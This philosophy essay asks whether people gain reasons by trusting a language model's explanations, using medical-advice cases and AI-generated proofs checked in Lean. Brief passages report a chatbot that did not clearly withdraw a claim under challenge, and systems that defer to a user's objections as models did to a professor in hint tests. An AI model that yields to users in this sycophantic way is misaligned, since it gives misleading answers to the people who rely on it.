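Baggio has a stronger point about where knowledge can begin. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, worked out structures that biologists had long been unable to determine. Biologists can learn these structures by trusting the system, at least once they have checked its predictions often enough to know how reliable it is. Nobody earlier in the chain knew the structures, so even Dummett's version of the principle fails. AlphaFold doesn't refute step 4, however, because biologists who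 trust a predicted shape because of the system's track record aren't relying on any explanation from it of why the protein has that shape.

In the master's thesis *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) considers systems that do offer explanations. DuVall argues that a language model can count as a credible expert in limited circumstances, but that it isn't a credible ordinary testifier under any of the main theories of testimony. On this view, people aren't justified in believing a claim merely because a language model made it.

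### A messenger who doesn't know the language

Carter and Nickel describe a case that shows, as the teachers and HealthBot-X do not, that a speaker can pass on a reason without understanding it. Rupert, who has laryngitis and a broken internet connection, writes down some questions for his provider. His eight-year-old son Ian phones the provider and repeats the answers to him. Ian doesn't understand any of the instructions, but Rupert follows them and gets back online.

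Suppose a Portuguese woman who takes lithium is staying at a guesthouse in Wales. While she is out, her pharmacist calls and leaves a message in Portuguese saying that she shouldn't take ibuprofen, because it makes the kidneys remove lithium more slowly. The receptionist speaks no Portuguese, but she has an excellent ear and later repeats the message sound for sound without understanding it. The guest is still about as well placed as if she had answered the phone herself, and her belief has all the support that the pharmacist's knowledge of kidneys can give it.

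Defenders of transmission call this hearsay. They say Ian and the receptionist work like answering machines, and the guest is really taking the pharmacist's word. That description is sensible, but it creates a problem for defenders of the main argument. If the guest can take the pharmacist's word through a receptionist who understands nothing, then perhaps Ruth can take the word of pharmacologists through a system that also understands nothing.

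| Case | Does the speaker believe it? | Does the speaker grasp the reasons? | Does someone earlier in the chain grasp them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stella on evolution | No | Yes | Yes, biologists |
| Stella on the particle | No | Yes | Yes, the three physicists, who don't believe it |
| Lilith on the climate | No | Yes | Yes, climate scientists |
| Lilith on the rats | No | Yes | No, though others understand the theory she applies |
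| Bertha | No | No, she thinks she saw a horse | No, the chain starts with her |
| The receptionist | No | No | Yes, the pharmacist |
| HealthBot-X | No | No, according to Baggio | Only in part: researchers understand the disease, but nobody has diagnosed Tom |
| The system that answers Ruth | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, pharmacologists |

In every row where a stated reason clearly supports what the hearer believes on the speaker's word, someone in the chain grasps that reason. In Bertha's case, neither she nor anyone before her grasps a reason to believe there was a deer, but she doesn't give Henry any reasons either. So none of these stories is a counterexample to step 4 in its most defensible form. A counterexample would need a speaker who cites a reason that neither she nor anyone before her grasps, and a hearer who gains that reason's support just by trusting her.

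So step 4 is too strong, because the kidney reason supports the guest's belief even though it doesn't support the receptionist's own claim. The support seems to have to start with someone who grasps the reason, and the speaker's words have to depend on what that person says. For example, if the pharmacist had said that ibuprofen was safe, the receptionist would have recited that instead. A language model blends an enormous number of texts and may not follow any particular expert so closely. The connection is probably good enough for the kidney reason, which pharmacologists have explained many times, but it is much less secure for an unusual combination of drugs that nobody has written about. In that case the support would have to start with the system, which could provide it only if it grasps the pharmacology.

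The guest's case also shows that a stated reason adds little for a hearer who merely trusts the speaker. If the pharmacist had left only the message "no ibuprofen", the guest's belief would still have rested on everything the pharmacist knows about kidneys. Hearing the mechanism gives her something more only if she can use it. Malfatti notes that a hearer who already understands part of a subject can come to understand more of it through true information from a speaker who understands none of it. If the guest knows roughly how her body gets rid of lithium, she can work out from the receptionist's recital that she should be careful with naproxen too, and so understand something the receptionist couldn't have explained to her.

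## Whether a source must be able to answer for what it says

If the Portuguese guest's husband doubts the message the receptionist recited, the guest can ring the pharmacist and ask her to explain it. If Ruth's husband asks how she can be sure that ibuprofen slows the kidneys, she has nobody to ring, because no pharmacologist told her so or expects to hear from her. Some philosophers think this matters more than whether the system understands anything. In their view, a speaker gives a hearer a reason to believe something by making herself answerable for it, which means that others may challenge her and she must then defend or withdraw what she said. If AI systems can't be answerable, Ruth may gain nothing by taking the system's word, even if it understands the pharmacology perfectly. The main argument's conclusion would then hold without steps 1 and 2.

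### Giving one's word

According to the assurance view, which Richard Moran defends in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), a speaker who tells someone something assumes responsibility for its truth, and this makes her utterance a reason to believe it. Such a reason differs in kind from ordinary evidence, since nobody can give an assurance by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the contrasting example of a fingerprint in an ice cream shop, which is evidence that someone was there whether or not he meant to leave it.

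Hinchman (2005) argues in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* that telling someone something is inviting them to trust you. Suppose a man looks as if he needs to know the time, and a woman tells him it's noon. If he understands her but doesn't think she has given him any reason to believe it, she may feel slighted. She would have no such complaint against a passer-by who overheard her and took no notice. Nor could she complain if the man had seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post, because then he would be doubting the watch and not her. On Hinchman's account, a speaker tells a hearer something when she intends him to gain a reason to believe it by recognising that intention, and he does recognise it.

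The invitation also puts the speaker under an obligation. If someone challenges the man about the time, he can hold the woman responsible for giving a reason, and if she has none, she is to blame for misleading him. Hinchman adds that only the person she told can make this complaint, and that the everyday standard for an adequate reason is not very high. Having looked at her watch would presumably be enough.

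Philosophers call it "epistemic buck-passing" when a hearer who can't meet a challenge refers the challenger to the speaker. Sanford Goldberg uses the idea to argue that testimony provides a distinctive kind of knowledge, even if hearers always need their own grounds for trusting a speaker. Baker and Clark (2017), in *Epistemic buck-passing and the interpersonal view of testimony*, distinguish a weaker from a stronger notion of buck-passing and argue that the stronger one favours the view that hearers don't always need such grounds. A woman whose pharmacist warned her about ibuprofen can refer her husband to the pharmacist when he asks about her kidneys, whereas Ruth can only repeat the sentence.

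The assurance view is often explained by comparing telling with promising. Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, finds the comparison weak. If a man promises to weed a neighbour's garden and she accepts, she has a good reason to count on him, even if he promised irresponsibly. But if he assures her that it rained in Portland and has no idea whether it did, she has no good reason to believe him. Moran allows for this by holding that an assurance gives the hearer some reason to believe, but that whether the reason is good depends on whether the speaker was sincere and took proper care in forming the belief. Schmitt argues that even this concedes too much, because an assurance may give people a practical reason to trust a speaker without giving them any reason to think the statement is true.

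Jennifer Lackey illustrates the same point with a case. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. She knows as much about your friend as you do, and neither of you has reason for doubt. Only you received an assurance, but it is hard to see how your belief could be better supported than hers. If the shop is closed, you can complain to your friend and Evelyn can't, but that doesn't affect how likely the shop is to be open. Small children are also a problem for the view. Hinchman's definition requires a hearer to recognise what a speaker intends him to recognise. Most children can't do this until they are five or six, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but they learn a great deal from their parents before then.

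The assurance view is therefore more convincing about what speakers owe their hearers than about what makes a belief likely to be true. Answerability can still be relevant to truth, because someone who expects to answer for a claim has a motive to check it first. But then it matters as a sign of reliability, and a source can be reliable without it, as a thermometer is.

### The testimony gap

The American philosopher Robert Brandom gives answerability a larger role. On his account, a person who asserts something commits herself to it and must be ready to justify it to others. They keep track of what she is committed to and what she is still entitled to claim. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad uses one of Brandom's examples to explain how this fixes what a claim means. Calling a raspberry red implies that it is ripe, but calling a blackberry red implies that it isn't. Understanding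 a claim means knowing what follows from it, what would support it and what it rules out, given whatever else one accepts.

The commitments extend to action. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks confidently into a room and announces that the house is on fire. He doesn't grab his favourite toy and run, and he has no idea that he should, so he can't really mean what he says. Brandom also describes a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" when it sees something red. The parrot may be as accurate as any person, but it isn't committed to anything, whereas a person who calls a thing red is committed to its being coloured and not green. Brandom compares the parrot to a measuring instrument that labels things without describing them.

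Sparrow and Flenady think that the outputs of AI systems are like the parrot's squawks. Their argument has five steps:

1. To assert something is to perform an act for which one is responsible.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. An output that nobody asserts gives no reason for belief in its own right.
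5. So a machine's output can justify a belief only if a human being vouches for it.

They call the result a "testimony gap", after the "responsibility gap" that arises when a machine does harm and nobody seems to be to blame. They point out that the two gaps often occur together. An AI system that only listed targets, which soldiers then routinely attacked, would be about as troubling as one that fired the weapons.

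To support the second premise, Sparrow and Flenady argue that a being can be responsible only if one can conceive of it feeling remorse and deserving punishment. People tell remorse from irritation by faces and tones of voice, and nothing would count as seeing remorse in something that looked like a filing cabinet. Sparrow and Flenady acknowledge that this is controversial, but think their argument will work with any other explanation of why machines aren't moral agents.

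That is doubtful, because the first two premises seem to be about different kinds of responsibility. Suppose a man who has never felt remorse tells a stranger that it's noon. When the stranger objects, he looks at a station clock and admits that his watch is fast. He seems to have made an assertion and withdrawn it without feeling remorse. Sparrow and Flenady point out that people also blame and punish each other for bad claims, as in professional malpractice. This shows that people can be morally responsible for what they assert, but not that only a moral agent can assert anything. They could reply that this man could conceivably feel remorse, whereas a machine could not. But then the argument depends on their views about faces and bodies after all.

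One of their supporting points is also dated. They wrote that ChatGPT could report that red things are coloured but couldn't stop at a red light. Driverless cars stop at red lights, and many language models now carry out tasks as well as describing them. If a system can act on what it outputs, Brandom's two-year-old is no longer a good comparison, and the argument against it has to depend on responsibility alone.

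### What the parrot's owner can infer

A footnote by Brandom poses a difficulty for the fourth premise. He allows that someone who hears the squawk may infer that something red is in front of the parrot, because the squawks reliably accompany red things. So a sound that asserts nothing can still be good evidence. Sparrow and Flenady quote this footnote with approval, yet they also write that a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless a person vouches for them. These two positions conflict unless anyone who draws such an inference counts as vouching.

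Brandom thinks that a human report still offers more than the parrot's squawk, because a hearer can use what the person says as a premise in her own reasoning, whereas with the parrot she has only the fact that it squawked. But the parrot's owner can reach much the same conclusions in two steps. He infers from the squawk that something red is nearby, and from this that the thing is coloured and isn't a lime. The parrot doesn't need the concept of red for this, because its owner has it.

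Suppose Ruth has asked the system about a hundred drug combinations, checked its answers with a pharmacist, and found 97 of them right. When it advises her against ibuprofen, she has a good reason to think the advice is sound. She still has nobody to refer her husband's question to, but she can answer it herself by saying that she has checked the system a hundred times. She also has nobody to reproach if the advice is wrong, which may be a real loss but doesn't affect how likely the advice is to be right.

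Ruth's record covers only the kinds of case she has checked. A parrot trained with red cards in daylight might squawk at a white card under a red lamp, and the system might likewise do worse on combinations rarer than those on Ruth's list. A careful pharmacist who knew the limits of her knowledge would warn Ruth when a question fell outside them. Ruth also has no record of how reliable the system's explanations are, and these can be wrong even when the advice works, as in Chacón Sartori's compiler experiment. Her hundred checks therefore support the "no" but give little support to the clause about her kidneys.

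Few people keep such records, so most depend on someone else to vouch for the system. Sparrow and Flenady suggest that a designer, manufacturer or regulator could do this. The person vouching needn't be able to explain how the system works. It may be enough that someone whose judgment others have found sound has watched it perform reliably over time. The community decides who is qualified to vouch and can change its mind later, much as judges revise the decisions of earlier judges. But someone who can only answer a challenge with "the machine said so" has offered an excuse rather than a justification.

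On this account, someone who vouches well for a system relies on the same kind of evidence as Ruth's hundred checks, though usually much more of it, and also takes responsibility for the system. Most of the justification for believing the system seems to come from the evidence. A manufacturer who vouched for an untested system would be fully answerable for it but would give Ruth no good reason to believe its advice. Companies often warn users that their chatbots can make mistakes and tell them to check anything important, which is close to declining to vouch. Ruth as first described therefore has neither a record of her own checks nor anyone who clearly vouches for this particular answer.

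### An instrument, a witness or neither

If Ruth infers from the system's record that its advice is sound, she seems to be treating the system as an instrument, like a thermometer. Ernest Sosa's account of beliefs based on instruments requires that the instrument be reliable and that the user have some basis for assuming that it is, such as its past results or another person's recommendation.

Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, objects that such theories leave out the content of what a chatbot produces. They can use facts about a phone's circuit and its owner's eyesight to explain how she learns from a green light that it has charged. But a chatbot produces sentences, which people need to examine for problems such as falsehood and prejudice. This is not a strong objection, since Ruth could treat the system as an instrument and still read its sentences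 critically. It does show why the comparison with a thermometer feels incomplete, because a thermometer never gives a reason for the temperature.

The other familiar category is testimony, but Freiman thinks the usual theories reserve it for people. They assume that a witness intends to tell people something, that others can assess her as a rational and responsible person, and that they can trust her and not merely rely on her. Elizabeth Fricker accordingly calls automated train announcements "fake testimony", although she accepts that a passenger who learns they are automated has no less reason to believe them. Christopher Green, by contrast, sees no need for a separate category if a belief from a machine has the same content and standing as one from a person, uses the same abilities in the hearer, and feels the same to her. Freiman replies that this threatens the distinction between people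 and machines, which matters for trust and responsibility. Green could answer that two sources can both give testimony even if they differ in many other ways.

Freiman's own proposal is a third category, "technology-based beliefs". These come from a source that isn't human, as beliefs based on instruments do, but have content expressed in ordinary language, as testimony does. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, gives the idea three conditions:

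1. The output states a proposition, or the hearer can infer one from it.
2. An AI system generates the proposition and an algorithm delivers it, with no other person directly involved.
3. Receiving it feels similar to receiving the same thing from a person.

The second condition excludes a defibrillator whose recorded voice tells bystanders where to attach the pads, and a phone that reads out a text message from the owner's brother. The third is a matter of degree, since talking to a lifelike robot is more like a human conversation than typing to a chatbot is. Responsibility stays with the people and institutions behind the system, but Freiman admits that so many of them contribute to each answer that it may be hard to say who is responsible for it.

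These conditions identify a kind of source, but not when anyone should believe it. Freiman's formal definition of knowledge through AI-testimony adds only that the proposition must be true. Taken literally, the definition would count Ruth as knowing the answer even if the system had picked it at random and happened to be right. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) makes a related complaint that Freiman had not discussed the conditions of justification for the earlier category in any depth.

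Iizuka suggests classifying beliefs by what the hearer does with the output. She regards the source as a witness if she takes the output at face value, and as an instrument if she interprets it first, as people do when they see 1:55:06 on a clock and conclude that it is about two. Ruth takes the system's advice at face value, but someone who thought that chatbots were overcautious about medicines might read the same "no" as "ask a pharmacist first". Iizuka's classification suits the main argument because step 4 is about hearers who take a system's word, whatever kind of thing the system is.

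Iizuka also shows how much a hearer can achieve by deciding which outputs to believe. Let *a* be the chance that an output is true, and let *b* be the chance that the hearer judges it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The chance that an output she believes is true is then

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If the system is right only 60% of the time but the hearer judges correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the outputs she believes will be true. If she judges no better than chance, only 60% of them will be. Ruth's judgment is probably close to chance on questions about kidneys. Iizuka warns that even people who are good at spotting falsehoods may have learned to do so from human signals that machines don't give, and that they may forget they are dealing with a machine.

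### Questioning books and chatbots

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) gives a more practical account of what is missing when nobody is accountable for a text. When a person makes a claim in public, she stakes some of her reputation on it, so others can learn which subjects she is reliable about. They can also cross-examine her, watch her views change as she keeps thinking, and trace the claim back to its source. Suppose David decides to shun Alice because Carol has called her a liar and Bob has called her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got their opinions from Eve, David has only one witness. In Benson-Tilsen's view, a language model's text repeats a rough consensus without sources, so readers can't trace it this way.

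The essay is mainly about people who publish a model's text as if someone had written it. Ruth comes close to this when she repeats the system's sentence to her husband, who will assume she can explain it unless she mentions where she got it. One reader objected that the essay's complaint applies in much the same way to hiring a ghostwriter, so it needn't depend on any theory about machines.

The point about Eve applies to anyone who consults these systems. If a second chatbot gives Ruth the same advice, she may take this as independent confirmation. But both systems may have learned from the same web pages, in which case she has made David's mistake.

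The inability to question a source is a weaker basis for the objection, because people can't question books either. Socrates complains in Plato's *Phaedrus* that written words give the same answer however one questions them. Yet students learn pharmacology from textbooks whose authors are dead. Benson-Tilsen could reply that the author staked her reputation when she published the book, and that her colleagues have been able to criticise it ever since. This is true of textbooks and helps explain why they are reliable, but it isn't true of every text. Lackey's example is the diaries of the poet Sylvia Plath, which were published after her death. Plath wasn't writing to tell anyone anything and can't answer for what she wrote, but a biographer can still learn from the diaries.

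A chatbot will at least reply if Ruth asks it about naproxen or where it found the point about the kidneys. Another reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay pointed out that GPT-5, given a hard enough task, looks things up and corrects its own mistakes. Whether this amounts to answering for a claim depends on how a system responds when someone challenges it.

In November 2025, Muhammad asked one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model answered that a ban would be disproportionate and that regulation would be better, partly because such companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort". He then asked it to reconsider the question in harsher terms, such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". It called for stronger regulation but still opposed a ban. Next he told it to assume that long-term studies had shown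 that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. The model agreed that this would contradict the benefits it had described, and said a ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread, but it never plainly withdrew its claim about comfort. Muhammad concludes that the model could describe how a rational person would revise her view but didn't clearly revise its own.

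The second challenge shows less than Muhammad suggests. He had made up the studies for the test, so an answer that began with "if" was reasonable. The studies also wouldn't have disproved the claim about comfort, since something can comfort people this evening and leave them worse off after a year. The test was one short conversation with one model, and many people would fail it too. Muhammad acknowledges that the test is narrow and that his standard is strict.

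A willingness to withdraw is a poor test unless the system can tell good challenges from bad ones. If Ruth objects that the American label only calls for careful observation of patients who take both drugs, the system should soften its advice but keep its point about the kidneys. If she objects that a friend takes both and feels fine, it should change neither. A system that gave way both times would only be deferring to her, as the models in the hint tests deferred to a professor. One that responded correctly to many such challenges would have the ability that answerability requires. It would also have shown that it could use its reasons, and the claim in step 1 is mostly that it can't.

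Answerability also includes responsibility, and here the chatbot still differs from a person. A pharmacist who admits a mistake to one customer is at fault if she repeats it with the next. If Ruth gets the chatbot to retract its answer, its underlying network normally doesn't change, so another woman who asks the same question tomorrow may get the old answer. Only the company that runs the chatbot can correct it for everyone, so the company is a better candidate for answerability.

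People may be able to get some of what an answerable speaker provides in other ways. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, take a reliabilist view of AI systems and don't require them to understand their outputs. They argue that people should trust such systems only if the systems show competence, behave well as sources of knowledge and produce claims that others can test, with technical records of where information came from. If such a record had linked the system's sentence about the kidneys to the FDA's label, Ruth could respond to her husband's question by showing him the study of the eleven volunteers, and he could take any remaining doubts to the people responsible for the label.

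## Judging the reasons for oneself

Nadia needs someone to answer for the advice less than Ruth does, because she can respond to some challenges herself. If a friend asks why slower removal matters, she can explain that she takes the same dose every day, so lithium enters her body as fast as before but leaves more slowly. Step 4 of the main argument doesn't apply to what she works out this way. If she could work out the system's whole justification, it wouldn't matter to her whether the system understood anything.

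Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes two ways an argument can justify a hearer in believing its conclusion. In direct argumentative justification, the hearer becomes justified in believing the conclusion by becoming justified in believing the premises and that they strongly support it. In indirect argumentative justification, the hearer can't assess the argument, but the speaker's performance gives her reason to think that the speaker knows the subject and is probably right. Goldman's example is a debate in which one expert answers every piece of evidence her opponent offers, while he answers none of hers. A listener who can't judge the answers may still take this pattern as a sign that the first expert knows more.

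Nadia is thinking about kidneys, so she has direct justification for at least part of the argument. Ruth can only think about the system. If the explanation makes her more confident because it sounds medically knowledgeable, her justification is indirect at best, and she hasn't even heard an opponent try to answer the explanation. Carol has neither kind of justification. She relies on the NHS's agreement with the advice, and Goldman lists agreement among experts as a separate source of evidence from their arguments.

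### Premises, support and omissions

A hearer who wants direct justification has to ask whether the premises are true, whether they support the conclusion, and whether the speaker has left out anything that counts against it. Goldman points out that a novice is usually worse placed than an expert on all three. The lithium argument is short, but it has more in it than the system's one sentence suggests:

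1. Ibuprofen makes the kidneys remove lithium more slowly.
2. If the kidneys remove lithium more slowly and the dose stays the same, the level in the blood rises.
3. Lithium becomes toxic at levels not far above those at which it works.
4. So a patient on lithium should avoid ibuprofen.

Nadia can see for herself that statement 2 is true. Statements 1 and 3 are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning they belong to the expert's field and an outsider can't tell from her own knowledge whether they are true. She understands them, but thinking harder won't tell her whether they are true. If she looked up the FDA's label, she would be trusting the FDA instead of the system, which is probably an improvement but still means taking someone's word.

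Nadia can see which conclusion the reasons support, but without numbers she can't tell how strongly they support it. The average rise of 15% in the study on the FDA's label would take a patient from 0.70 to about 0.81 millimoles per litre, which is just above the usual target range and well below the level at which symptoms of poisoning typically appear. So the average effect alone doesn't justify a flat "no". The case for caution depends on patients who react more strongly than average, who are also losing fluid, or who show symptoms at lower levels. If Nadia assumes that slower removal means poisoning, she overestimates the support, and to correct herself she needs more facts that she can't check.

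Omissions are the hardest to detect, since the answer gives no sign of them. For instance, the system left out the American label's milder advice. A patient whose doctor already tests her blood often might weigh the answer differently if she knew about that advice. Nadia would notice the omission only if she knew the subject or looked it up.

Mathematics is different in this respect. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes an example from the writer David Bessis. A straight line can cross a circle in at most two points, and anyone who doubts this can try to picture a line that crosses in three and be convinced by failing. If the premises of a valid proof are true, no further fact can undermine the conclusion, so a reader needn't worry about what the author left out. But if Nadia tries and fails to imagine how the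 advice about ibuprofen could be wrong, that may be because she knows too little pharmacology.

### Reasons that the hearer cannot follow

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig asked whether a layperson has good reasons to believe a claim if she has good reasons to think that an expert does, but couldn't follow the expert's reasons if she heard them. Hardwig thought that she does, which means a person can reasonably believe something without having any of the evidence for it. Otherwise, most of what educated people believe about medicine and physics would be unreasonable. He thought that scientists are often in the same position, and cited a physics paper with 99 authors, who had to rely on one another for parts of the work they could not have done themselves.

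Goldman agrees with Hardwig that the layperson lacks the expert's reasons (R), but she may have her own reasons (R*) for thinking that the expert's reasons are good. Goldman objects to Hardwig calling a layperson's reliance on an expert "blind", because the word suggests that she could have no rational justification for it, and R* would give her one.

This seems the right answer to Hardwig's question. The expert's reasons do not become hers, but she can have different reasons that support the same claim. The difference appears when someone challenges the claim. Suppose a friend tells Ruth and Nadia that ibuprofen hardly affects how fast the kidneys remove lithium if the patient drinks plenty of water. Nadia doesn't know whether this is true, but she can see that, if true, it would remove the reason for the advice. Ruth can't tell whether it is even an objection, so she can only ask whether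 her friend is more trustworthy than the system.

Hardwig assumes that the expert has the reasons, but according to step 1, the system doesn't have them. R* doesn't require the system to have them, however. Ruth might have grounds for thinking that there are good reasons for the advice, and that pharmacologists have them, without supposing that the system does too.

### Long arguments

Someone who can follow every step of an argument may still misjudge one. Suppose Nadia reads an argument with 20 steps. She judges each step correctly 98% of the time, and her mistakes are independent of one another. Her chance of judging every step correctly is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. It would be about 92% for an argument of four steps and about 13% for one of 100. To have a 95% chance of judging all 20 steps correctly, she would have to judge each one correctly about 99.7% of the time.

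A second reading would help a great deal if it were independent of the first. Her chance of getting a given step wrong both times would be 1 in 2,500, and her chance of getting every step right at least once would be above 99%. But people who misread a line the first time tend to misread it again. The 67% also isn't the probability that the conclusion is true, because her slip may be at a step that was sound anyway, and a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

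David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that the rules of mathematics are certain, but people apply them with faculties that sometimes fail, so their conclusions are only probable. He observed that no mathematician fully trusts a new proof when he first finds it. The mathematician's confidence grows each time he goes over the proof, grows again when his friends approve, and is greatest when scholars generally accept it. Hume went on to argue that a person's estimate of her own reliability is also fallible, as is her estimate of that estimate, and so on until no confidence remains. That doesn't follow, because an estimate of one's own reliability can be too low as easily as too high.

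Even professional mathematicians sometimes accept proofs that contain bad steps. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on AI and mathematics, reports that the company Axiom Math recently had an AI system translate the classification of finite simple groups into computer-checkable form. The original proof takes up tens of thousands of pages, and no human had fully understood it. Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, so the mathematicians who relied on those papers had not been led to a false theorem.

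### When a program does the checking

A computer can go through a million steps without getting tired, so it is the obvious remedy for Hume's problem. But relying on one is hard to reconcile with the idea that someone has to grasp the reasons. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions have the same one. For part of their proof, a computer checked well over a thousand arrangements of regions, far more work than anyone could do by hand.

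Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians who accepted the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had changed what they meant by "proof". A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end, and nobody had done that with this one. They had good evidence that a reliable machine had run the right program, so Tymoczko concluded that their knowledge of the theorem rested partly on experiment. He compared them to imaginary Martians who are so impressed by a brilliant mathematician called Simon that they accept any result that comes with the words "Simon says".

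Tyler Burge disagreed in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). In earlier work, which Goldman quotes, Burge had held that people are entitled to accept what is "presented as true" and intelligible to them unless they have stronger reasons not to. He extended this to computers, arguing that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, even if that source is only the people who built the machine. A mathematician therefore needn't test the machine before accepting its result. Her knowledge of the theorem can then be a priori, meaning that her justification for it does not come from experience.

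On either account, the mathematician lacks direct argumentative justification, because she hasn't followed the argument. The dispute is about what she has instead, and recent experience favours giving evidence a large role. Many mathematicians now use Lean, a language for writing proofs precisely enough that a program can check them. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura 2026) explains that this invalid proof exploited a mistake in Lean's kernel, the small program that does the checking. A second checker, written separately, also accepted the proof because of a different mistake in the version Kumar used. Burge could say that such discoveries only defeat an entitlement people already had. But after July, a sensible mathematician would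 want to know which checkers had accepted a proof, and she would need evidence to find out.

Lean's developers fixed the kernel an hour after receiving the report, and have since added more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of them, con-leche, comes with a proof of its consistency, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, and the proof assumes that a version of set theory is consistent, so one still has to trust both the kernel and that assumption. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that using several checkers helps because a bug in one will hopefully not be in another. Nadia's second reading relies on the same reasoning, which is weaker in both cases if the mistakes are not independent. It is reassuring that the Collatz case required two unrelated bugs at once, but it also shows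 that such a coincidence can happen.

A proof checker doesn't understand number theory. It compares strings of symbols with rules. But if someone swapped two letters in a proof and broke it, the checker would reject it, while a student who recites Euclid from memory might not notice. Because the checker can tell valid steps from invalid ones, its verdict depends on the reasons even though it doesn't understand them.

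### The manuscripts and the Riemann hypothesis

A single error can invalidate more than the argument it occurs in. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error ruined an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

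None of those three came with Lean code. About 45% of the manuscripts did, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena by Kevin Buzzard, who specializes in formal proof at Imperial College London. Readers had to check the other 400 or so by hand or take them on trust. OpenAI says the model spent an average of about three hours on each result, and few referees could read a manuscript that quickly.

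Anyone with a suitable computer can check the rest. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes downloading all the formal proofs in the release and confirming that they were internally consistent, "not that I understood any of them". His position resembles Ruth's, except that he can test the reasoning without following it. No comparable check exists for the claim about the kidneys. Someone could write the lithium argument in Lean and have a program confirm that the conclusion follows, but they would have to assume the effect of ibuprofen.

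The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, is an extreme case of this. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that there was no human-readable paper, and that Alpöge had said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community certified the result within about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that several independent checkers accepted it.

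No human has read the whole proof, but people who know about the checks are very well justified in believing the theorem. The proof's 17 million lines contribute to that justification, because the checkers would have rejected them if a step had failed. So reasons that nobody understands can support a hearer's belief, provided she has better evidence than the word of whoever cites them. This isn't a counterexample to step 4, because she doesn't simply trust the source, but it does count against any general claim that a reason is useless to people until somebody understands it.

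Some mathematicians and philosophers are still dissatisfied. In the Proofs and Prompts essay, Friedman says he believes what Lean has verified, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He says he doesn't *know* a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. By that strict standard, mathematicians don't know many of the theorems they cite from colleagues. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. This is a reasonable view of what mathematicians want from proofs, but it is no reason to doubt the theorem. Buzzard, whom McBurnett quotes, describes what is missing more exactly: "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

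### What a person still has to grasp

The checkers confirm that the code proves a formal statement. A person has to make sure that the statement means what everyone thinks it means, and Buzzard puts this first among the questions to ask about any Lean proof. His example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero. If someone forgets this and writes the theorem for all natural numbers, the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces the version that Anthropic's AI system proved, which avoids the problem by requiring a, b and c to be greater than zero.

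Nobody could prove the faulty version, so someone would soon notice that mistake. A true statement that is weaker than the advertised one is more dangerous, since its proof will pass every check. Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and says that for about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code proved the full conjecture.

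Checking the statement can itself be a lot of work. To understand Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a mathematician has to understand definitions that fill about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check because it was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. A number theorist who knows Lean can judge the statement directly and let software check the 17 million lines of code.

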